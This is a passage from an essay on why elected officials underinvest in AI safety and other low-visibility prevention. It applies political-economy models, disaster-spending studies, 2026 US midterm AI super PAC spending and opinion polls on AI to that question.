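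Mani and Mukand use their model of visibility and public goods to explain why India prevented famines after independence but did much worse against malnutrition, which kills more people but less conspicuously. In the model, more political competition first widens the gap in provision between visible and less visible goods, and the gap narrows only at high levels of democracy. A good can also have low visibility because it is complex, meaning that its outcome depends on many things besides the government's competence. By that standard, protection against severe harm from AI has very low visibility, since it also depends on companies, foreign governments and criminals.

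Counterterrorism is a closer parallel to AI misuse, because the danger comes from people who adapt. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models Schneier's contrast between measures against one tactic, which the public can observe, and general work such as intelligence, which it cannot. In the model, electoral pressure leads governments to spend too much on the observable measures. The waste is greatest when terrorists have many tactics to switch between. People who want to misuse AI can also switch, for example from a closely guarded chatbot to a model they can download and run themselves.

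One of his remedies is to make office more valuable, so that the government tries harder to please voters on security. But *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that stronger incentives can make it harder for voters to learn which officials to keep. If effort can make up for a lack of talent, a weak official who works very hard gets results that look like a talented official's.

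### Why voters might punish prevention

Officials in all these models neglect protection because voters can't see it. In Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), by contrast, voters see the spending on protection, know they would gain from more of it, and still vote out anyone who provides more.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) models elections in which politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Voters are fully rational and are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect these incumbents at very high rates. The paper attributes this to mistrust, because voters expect the government to spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently.

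A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these beliefs fit together. A prevention programme costs $1 billion. An honest official running it prevents $2 billion of expected damage, while a self-dealing official steers contracts to friends and prevents $0.6 billion. Of every 100 incumbents, 80 are honest and 20 are self-dealing.

Most incumbents want another term more than anything else, and they expect to lose if they fund the programme. Only 8 of the 80 honest ones care enough to fund it anyway. The self-dealers have more to gain because they take money from the programme, and 12 of the 20 fund it despite the risk of defeat. So 60% of the incumbents who fund prevention are self-dealers, compared with 10% of those who don't. An untested challenger has a 20% chance of being a self-dealer.

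Voters who want honest government therefore remove the 20 incumbents who funded the programme and keep the other 80. Each choice is rational and confirms what the incumbents expected. Yet the programmes were worth having, because they prevented an average of $1.16 billion of damage for each $1 billion spent. Voters also know that the 80 incumbents they kept would each have prevented about $1.86 billion of damage with the same money.

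Voters would like to reward prevention, but the same vote also decides who will handle the next budget. By election day the incumbent has already spent the money, so voters cannot credibly promise to keep an official they suspect of self-dealing. Honest officials foresee this and hold back from spending. Most of the officials who do spend are therefore self-dealing, which justifies the voters' suspicion.

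Anything that shows voters the official's motive, such as published contracts or an independent audit of the spending, would weaken this trap, as would a programme from which nobody could profit. The trap also depends on corrupt officials wanting prevention more than honest ones do. If corrupt officials made their money from rebuilding after disasters, paying for prevention would be a sign of honesty.

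Public spending on AI safety could arouse the same mistrust. Voters who have heard that large companies use regulation to burden smaller rivals might suspect that an official who proposes a $1 billion testing agency works for those companies. A pledge costs nothing and creates no contracts, so it gives them no reason to suspect anyone.

Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, assume instead that the incumbent wants only re-election, and get nearly the opposite result. The incumbent can pay to prevent a possible disaster. A competent incumbent knows the true probability *p* of the disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average. If the incumbent acts, there is a probability *y* that voters never learn whether the action was necessary. For example, a floodgate that holds back all the water leaves no evidence that there would have been a flood.

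Suppose first that voters judge only whether the decision looks right on election day. An incumbent who does nothing loses if disaster strikes, which has probability *p*. One who acts loses only if there was no danger and voters find out, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*). The incumbent therefore acts when

*p* > (1 − *y*) / (2 − *y*).

If voters always learn the truth, the incumbent acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If they learn it one time in ten, a 9% chance of disaster is enough. For the two-year disaster above, which has a chance of about 2%, the incumbent acts only if *y* is at least 98%. The public's ignorance encourages prevention in this model because voters give an official who acts the benefit of the doubt, whereas Gailmard and Patty's voters suspect such an official.

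Fishman and Klunover then let voters also judge the incumbent's competence from the decision, which makes policy worse. Suppose that incompetent incumbents always act, and competent ones act only when the danger is high. Acting then becomes a sign of incompetence, so no incumbent who wants re-election will do it. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent acts or that none does, whatever the competent ones know. If the model applies to AI, an official with an excellent scientific briefing would choose the same policy as one with no briefing.

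### Pandering

Political scientists say that a politician panders by choosing the policy voters think is best for them while knowing that another would serve them better. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modeled this in 2001. Snyder (2011) recounts Shotts's example of Earl Warren, who was running for re-election as governor of California in 1950 when he proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers. His later writings show that he expected the oath for state employees to be ineffective.

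In the 2001 model, the executive has private information about which policy is right, and voters may or may not learn the result before they vote. Suppose that after a scare, voters think there is a 70% chance that the right response is to ban a type of AI product and a 30% chance that it is to pay for better testing. Half of politicians are competent and always know which response is right. The rest have advisers who are right 80% of the time.

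One of these less competent officials hears from the advisers that testing is better. Even allowing for the voters' good reasons to favour a ban, the advisers are 63% likely to be right, so a public-spirited official would choose testing. But if all officials followed their own information, competent ones would choose the ban 70% of the time and the others only 62%. Choosing the ban would therefore raise the voters' estimate of the chance that an official is competent from 50% to 53%, and choosing testing would lower it to 44%.

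If the challenger's chance of being competent is 50%, voters who learn nothing more will keep an official who chose the ban and remove one who chose testing. An official who chooses testing therefore stays in office only if voters learn in time that testing was right, while one who chooses the ban stays unless they learn this. If *L* is the chance that voters learn the result before the election, the official's chance of staying in office is 0.63*L* with testing and 1 − 0.63*L* with the ban. Testing gives the better chance only when *L* is above 79%, and *L* is close to zero for a measure against a rare disaster.

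The official is also tempted to pander only when the race is close. Against a challenger with only a 40% chance of being competent, the official can choose testing and still win. Against one with a 54% chance, the official will lose unless events prove the choice right, and so picks the policy more likely to work. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents whose approval was far above or far below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions, and that presidents followed public opinion most closely as re-election approached.

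A better-informed press usually reduces pandering, but Shotts and Scott Ashworth found exceptions. An official considering a sound but unpopular policy may fear that journalists will mistakenly condemn it. That fear disappears if journalists almost never criticise the official. This matters for technical AI measures because reporters are more likely than usual to misjudge them.

Pandering can also spread through a legislature. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models legislators who may misrepresent their private evidence to colleagues to get a popular policy adopted. *When Do Elections Encourage Ideological Rigidity?* (2007) shows that politicians may also ignore new information to prove that they share their voters' leanings, and that they have more reason to do so when voters know less about the policy.

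Whether pandering weakens AI safety policy depends on what is popular. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that citizens tend to prefer safety to innovation and government regulation to self-regulation by companies. A pandering official would therefore choose a government safety rule, which could be better than what the companies want. But a rule that only looks strict would also satisfy this broad preference.

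### How well the models fit AI

Each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

| Model | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhew | Officials favour measures that voters can trace to them | Voters notice the claims |
| Rogoff | Governments move money from investment to visible spending before elections | Voters learn about investment only after they vote |
| Mani and Mukand | Governments neglect goods whose results are hard to read | Voters judge ability by results and cannot see how the government divides its resources |
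| Bueno de Mesquita | Governments spend too much on observable security | The government's priorities differ from the voters' |
| Gailmard and Patty | Voters remove officials who spend more on prevention | Voters cannot tell officials' motives |
| Fishman and Klunover | Competent officials ignore what they know | Voters look for competence, and officials care only about re-election |
| Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts | Officials choose popular policies against their own information | The race is close, and voters probably won't learn the result in time |

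Rapid AI progress weakens the assumption that disaster will fall in somebody else's term. If the yearly chance of disaster were 10%, and a measure halved it, an incumbent would face a 19% chance of disaster over two years without the measure and just under 10% with it. The measure would add about nine points to the incumbent's chance of re-election, enough to outweigh a good deal of lobbying, but only if officials believed the yearly chance was that high. Voters would still learn little from years without a disaster. A voter who was 50% sure that an effective measure was in place would be only about 53% sure after two such years.

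Voters would find it much easier to judge a rule if the incidents it targets were frequent. Suppose that people expect 20 serious AI-assisted frauds a year without a new rule and 10 with an effective one. If there are 10 in the first year, someone who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should now be about 96% sure that it works. A regulator who deals with a common harm can therefore earn a reputation within one term.

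Rapid growth in AI use makes this comparison misleading. If AI use doubles in a year, a rule that halves the rate of fraud leaves the number of cases unchanged, and voters see no improvement. They can credit the rule only if someone measures AI use as well as the number of incidents.

A good record on fraud is also weak evidence of protection against catastrophe. Leicht points out in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that escalating harms often force governments to act, as when the Three Mile Island accident turned opinion against nuclear power. With AI, however, the first serious accident could be the catastrophe. Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *The Problem of Prevention* that when people understand a risk poorly, good experience can rationally lead them to underestimate it and take too little care. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% starts with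 an average estimate of 5.5%, which falls to about 4.4% after five years without a disaster. This reasoning is sound for a stable hazard, but five years without a disaster from weaker models are poor evidence about much stronger ones.

Voters who know they can't judge technical measures may leave more of these decisions to officials, as they do with interest rates. An official whom voters trust to decide has less need to pander, so voters' difficulty in judging such measures may not strengthen every model in the table, though it seems to at first. Voters are more likely to defer to officials on the choice of evaluation methods than on a question where most people already have a view, such as whether children should use AI companions.

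Most of these models also assume that the measure matters to voters on election day. Leicht, writing after the Paris AI summit of 2025, argued that people support safety regulation when pollsters ask but don't rank it among their priorities. If that still holds, an official loses few votes by neglecting AI safety and gains few by pandering on it, so organised interests will have more influence than the election models imply. The voters these models describe are easier to study in natural disasters, where there is a long record of spending and votes. Healy and Malhotra used that record to show that voters rewarded spending on relief but not on preparedness.

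## Election results as evidence of what voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in each US county with how that county then voted for president. It covers the five elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties, and adds up spending over the three years before each vote. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families after a storm. Preparedness spending included flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

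Counties differ in many ways that affect their votes, so the study compared each county with itself over time and removed whatever moved the whole country in a given election. In simplified form, the equation was:

vote share = *β₁* × damage + *β₂* × relief + *β₃* × preparedness + *β₄* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

Healy and Malhotra estimated how relief and preparedness spending affected the percentage of the vote won by the president's party, measuring each kind of spending as the natural logarithm of one plus dollars per person. They estimated the coefficient on relief, *β₂*, at 0.454, more than three standard errors above zero. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person therefore gained the president's party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points, at roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. They estimated the coefficient on preparedness, *β₃*, at −0.136,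 with a standard error of 0.104, so they detected no gain for the party from preparedness spending.

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it didn't work, so the study also compared each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million and 0.105% of average damage was $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within four years. Because a levee lasts much longer than that, Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles, reducing them by about a third each time for interest and wear, and concluded that $1 of preparedness was worth about $15.

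The $15 estimate is very uncertain because the 0.105 it is based on has a standard error of 0.042. The data are compatible with a return of anywhere from about $3 to about $27. The $15 is also an average, and the next dollar would buy less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. But even $3 back for every dollar would be a good return.

### What vote shares say about motives

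County totals can rule out some explanations for why voters ignored preparedness, though they cannot show what voters were thinking. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one term, so the reason was not that they credited the work to an earlier president. Short memories don't explain it either, because spending in the last year had about the same effect as spending over three years. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones.

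The best-supported explanation is that voters reward money paid to them personally. Direct payments to individuals raised the vote for the president's party, while relief that benefited a whole community, such as debris removal, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data reveal little about whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. Voters' apparent preference for relief over prevention may be mostly a preference for personal payments over public goods. That would be just as bad for AI safety, since a testing laboratory is also a public good.

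Gailmard and Patty's theory, in which voters suspect officials who spend on prevention, predicts that preparedness spending loses votes. The estimate of −0.136 weakly supports this but is too imprecise to show whether voters are suspicious or indifferent. The spending was also not randomly assigned. Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra point of their previous vote for the president's party. The equation controls for the previous vote, but if an administration sent money where it already expected gains, relief would look more effective than it was.

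Voters sometimes support prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved Proposition 1E, which borrowed $4.1 billion for flood control. It won 67% in Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little from most of the money. In New Orleans itself, interest in flood protection didn't last. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as the top priority. The questions differed, which accounts for some of the drop.

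Hurricane Katrina is also an exception to the pattern of voters rewarding disaster relief. The government sent the Gulf Coast more than $94.8 billion, but the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, perhaps because news coverage had focused on the botched initial response.

Healy and Malhotra found one hint that officials can earn votes for preparedness by making it visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those communities than elsewhere. But the agency chose the communities, and they may have differed from other places in other ways.

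### How much AI money, and where it went

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their critics both spent heavily. Many accounts reported a total of $250 million, but that figure includes cryptocurrency spending, which *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) put at $170 million. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026).

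Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, used a different tracker that gave a total of $72.3 million. Groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stronger rules or oppose the industry outright spent $44.4 million.

Leading the Future, the main network favoring light regulation, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit it funded from spending the money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance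 and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates openly over AI.

These totals leave out a lot of money. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), several times what their side spent directly on federal races. WYSU (2026) reported that the network also funded a group backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave more than $400 million to midterm campaigns, which is not counted as AI super PAC money.

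By Sledge's count, the two big networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Only 5% of their direct spending up to late October went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

### The Bores primary

Bores, a New York state assemblyman, wrote the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* estimates that Public First spent about $13 million on his side, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) estimates that all the pro-safety super PACs together spent $19 million. He came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39%.

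Voters who wanted a frontier safety law could choose either man, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supports a moratorium on new data centres. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether voters reward support for such a law. It does suggest that writing the law helped his opponent less than other advantages helped Lasher, who had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York.

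Some advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future stepped in, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores also had more than $13 million of friendly advertising, which would normally raise a candidate's poll numbers even without a backlash. Leading the Future did not claim the result as a victory. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who favour a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

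Defeating Bores may have been only part of the aim. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent against the author of a safety bill might decide not to write one, even knowing that Bores would probably have lost anyway, and no election result would reflect that decision.

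Money can matter more in a primary that fewer people follow. In March, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, who won his party's nomination. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention artificial intelligence, apart from a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Voters who liked the advertisement could not have known from it that they were helping an AI lobby. Gober might have won without it, since super PACs tend to support candidates who are already ahead.

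### The competitive races in November

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner on the morning after the election. The side with AI or crypto money had lost nine. Most of the money on the losing side came from crypto, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, so the nine losses are weak evidence about AI spending. The results look different when only the AI spending that White listed is counted.

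| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) |
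| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
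| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. The Democrat won every race except Nebraska's, where Ricketts faced an independent. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group allied with Leading the Future, and their side lost all six races it spent in. Public First won two of its three, but its Republican in Alabama lost, as Leading the Future's Republicans did elsewhere.

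The day after the 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. According to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, pro-AI groups had spent about $29 million on candidates by late October, about $18.5 million of it on Republicans. A swing that large toward Democrats would have hurt those Republicans whatever voters thought of AI.

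The same caution applies to the groups that won. All eleven candidates that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance attacked lost. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran advertisements against six Republicans. If each had an 80% chance of losing in such a year even without the advertisements, all six would lose about a quarter of the time, and more often if a national swing affected them all. Guardrails Alliance's record is a little more informative because it attacked candidates of both parties, but it had only five targets.

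### What voters were responding to

Public First and Leading the Future, the groups with the most money, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their advertisements largely avoided AI, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. Because these races were fought over other issues, their results cannot show how voters judge AI safety.

In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, report that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, and consider it unclear how much AI affected the results. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so its results don't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about engineered pandemics.

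The ballot measures are much better evidence, because each put a single question to voters with no candidate attached. Voters voted against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. People mostly propose such measures where a project has already angered neighbours, so the result overstates national opposition, but it is still lopsided.

A data centre is easy to judge because residents can see the building, worry about its water use, and blame it for their power bills. It resembles Edelman's traffic light, where people know whether they got what they asked for. Residents can't see the danger from a model that might help design a pathogen in the same way.

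South Carolina's Senate race may show voters punishing a candidate for supporting something as visible as data centres. Graham, who had taken her late brother's Senate seat in July, said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Andrews called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. By late October a poll had them tied at 48% in a strongly Republican state, and Andrews won. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win key races. Hashim thinks AI decided votes only in some local contests and ballot measures. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that night, so Andrews might have won without the data centre issue.

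Other results also make the issue look less powerful. In Utah's June primaries, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who made a huge proposed data centre a central issue, although Moore never directly opposed it. Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, sponsored a bill to stop data centres from pushing grid costs onto households, and lost.

A few winners did campaign on issues closer to catastrophic risk. El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, but he tied the issue to jobs and affordability. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and then won his June race for the state senate without help from a Democratic wave. These cases show that a candidate can take such positions and still win, but not that the positions gained votes.

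An ambitious official would therefore learn from 2026 to oppose the local data centre. Making developers pay for their own power lines protects households from the real harm of higher bills, but does not prevent theft of a model's weights. A wave of moratoriums might slow AI development by limiting computing power, and Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that they could affect about 45% of planned US expansion. Moratoriums might reduce severe risks for a while, or developers might build in other countries instead. The voters who passed those measures were mostly deciding about their own town.

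### Did concentrated money lose to a diffuse public?

In the $9 example, five firms on one side faced a public that had no reason to organise. In the 2026 midterms, the firms disagreed, and the side calling for more rules spent more. Much of that side's money also came from rich donors. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC that spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his Colorado primary. The results cannot show how a united industry would fare against unorganised voters, because no such contest took place.

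The election results fit Olson's observation that small groups do best on narrow questions and worse on ones that divide the country. AI and crypto money together did well in primaries, where White's *Election results* counts 72% of it as going to the winning side in the 88 seats examined. In November the same industries lost most of the close races. The comparison is loose, since party swings decide general elections but not primaries, and super PACs back many primary candidates because they expect them to win.

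Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but didn't mention the Republicans it had backed who lost. Stan reports that most Republicans lost, whichever AI camp had backed them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Crypto's main super PAC network, Fairshake, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Any AI group can achieve a similar win rate by spending mostly in safe seats.

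Win rates are a poor measure of what AI money bought. A super PAC that spends $200,000 supporting a legislator who was certain to win changes no votes in the district, but it may get its calls returned when a committee takes up preemption. Voters who turned out against a data centre will probably never hear about the committee meeting. The better test of whether AI money failed in 2026 is how the safe-seat winners it supported vote on AI bills over the next two years.

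## Surveys and experiments on what voters want

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters want from how counties voted. Other researchers asked people directly, and most found strong support for preventing disasters.

### Experience and information

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans online, using quotas to match the sample to the population. They asked each person to divide $100 million of public money between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness.

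According to a common theory, people who live through a disaster learn from it and want more preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino tested this by asking respondents about evacuations, injuries and losses in the past ten years, and by matching their counties to records of disaster damage. Neither measure predicted how respondents divided the money. The third who reported the most experience of disasters gave preparedness 0.6 percentage points more than the third who reported the least, and the true difference is unlikely to exceed 2.5 points. A serious AI accident might therefore do little to change which policies people prefer. It could still help a new law pass by drawing the attention of voters and legislators, as Wilson thought, but the survey did not measure attention.

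Information had more effect than experience. Bechtel and Mannino told a random third of respondents that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group allocated an average of nearly $50 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million among people who weren't told this, a modest increase given the size of the claimed savings. Republicans and Democrats responded alike.

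The survey also described a local dam that would reduce future flood damage by about $20 million. Each respondent read a randomly assigned cost of $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, and had no other dam to compare it with. On a ten-point scale, average support was 6.8 for the $2 million dam and 6.3 for the $14 million one. People liked the idea of protection, but the $2 million dam gained only half a point more support even though it returned seven times as much per dollar. Voters judging an AI law usually have nothing to compare it with either.

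### Prevention compared with relief

Bechtel and Mannino treat the 48% as a sign that the public wants too little preparedness. Gilens and colleagues treat it as strong support, because preparedness gets only a few per cent of federal disaster spending. Their reading is better for judging whether voters are holding officials back. The exact figure is less informative, since people asked to divide money between two options tend to choose a split near the middle.

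Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using quota samples. In 2021, 69% of respondents wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Even among people with little trust in government, a strong majority chose prevention. Respondents also rated the risk of corruption as a weaker reason to favour relief than several others, which counts against the mistrust that Gailmard and Patty's model depends on.

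They then asked how likely respondents would be to re-elect an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher when the governor had spent more on prevention than when the governor had refused to spend more. For relief, the share was 1.5 points higher.

People seem to have held these views before the survey. Before any question mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up when writing down their thoughts about disaster spending, and 33% brought up relief. Arguments for relief somewhat reduced support for putting prevention first. On a scale from 0 to 1, that support averaged 0.80 among people who had read only arguments for prevention and 0.72 among those who had also read arguments for relief.

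Part of the support for prevention probably came from the Covid pandemic. Between 2021 and 2023, support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points, about twice as much as support for more spending on relief. The survey's wording also raised support for prevention. It defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents didn't have to judge whether the spending would work, and a performative measure with the same label would have received the same approval.

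Gilens and colleagues also looked beyond surveys and found 11 measures between 1990 and 2022 in which a state legislature had asked voters to approve disaster prevention and nothing else. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all measures referred by state legislatures in a similar period. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly below average. The researchers could compare a poll with a vote only once, for Proposition 1E, California's flood-control measure. Two weeks before the election, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion supported it, about five points below its share of the actual vote.

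*Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The researchers told members of the public what their state spent on preparedness and relief, what the average state spent, and how much damage past disasters had done. On average, people thought their state should spend about six times as much on both. Such a large increase suggests they were not thinking hard about the cost, but they showed no preference for relief over preparedness.

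The legislators believed that voters cared more about relief, and they reported responding less to voters' wishes on preparedness. Some officials may therefore neglect prevention because they misread the public, which is closer to honest error than to cynicism. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* adds that figures on past losses can raise support for preparedness, even without a forecast of future losses. An official can cite past losses to support a rule against AI-assisted fraud, but has only forecasts to support one against an engineered pandemic.

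### How popular prevention can win no votes

An issue's salience is how much it matters to people when they decide how to vote. A policy can have majority support but almost no salience, so surveys can correctly show that most people favor it even when it has little effect on election results.

Suppose that, as in the 2021 survey, 690 of 1,000 voters want prevention first and 200 want relief first. The incumbent spends heavily on prevention, but only 2% of voters hear about it, and only one in ten of those lets it decide their vote. The incumbent gains about 1.4 votes from people who favour prevention and loses 0.4 from people who favour relief. The net gain of one vote, or 0.1 percentage points, is too small to show up in Healy and Malhotra's county data. If the incumbent instead sends relief cheques to 50 of the 1,000, and one in five of them votes for the incumbent in return, that gains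 ten votes, even though most of the electorate would have preferred prevention. The shares who hear about the prevention spending and act on it are invented, but the imaginary governor experiment sets both artificially high, because it tells every respondent what the governor did and asks about nothing else.

Voters who care about prevention also need to know which officials to credit for it. In a 2012 Vanderbilt University poll, only 11% of Tennessee voters could name their state representative, according to Route Fifty's *Are elections enough to keep state legislators in check?* (2023). To reward a legislator for a good AI law, a voter would have to find out that the law existed, that it worked, and how the legislator had voted on it.

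Legislators may also worry about voters less than the election models assume. Matsusaka (2025) compared majority opinion in state legislators' districts with 4,192 of their votes on 33 laws. The votes matched majority opinion 66% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Legislators' own ideology explained most of their votes, and Matsusaka found no reliable evidence that close elections or media attention made them vote more in line with their constituents. If the same is true of AI bills, voters influence these bills mainly by electing legislators who already share their views, and showing a sitting legislator a poll would achieve little.

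### What people tell pollsters about AI

AI polls in the autumn of 2026 found wide support for caution. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September. In the survey, 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

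Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults published the same month, found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. On the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

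*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys about AI. In all five, more people were negative than positive. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In the Pew Research Center's version, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle. Americans' unease about AI is therefore well established, but the exact percentages depend on how the question is worded.

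Agreement between the parties is less secure. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If the gap keeps growing, legislators could use safety rules to show which side they are on, and they would have less reason to care whether the rules work.

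Voters also don't clearly favor either party on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party would handle it better. A politician could therefore still earn a reputation on AI safety, but at present few voters would know which party to reward.

British opinion is similar. In one poll, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% worried that the government cares more about the technology industry than about public safety. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, measured willingness to act in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored how strongly each harm moved people to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58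 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial also measured some actual behaviour. It is the best direct evidence of the gap between concern and salience in AI, though its participants were British, unlike those in the American polls. Its results also fit the American midterms, where voters rejected data centres in almost every local ballot.

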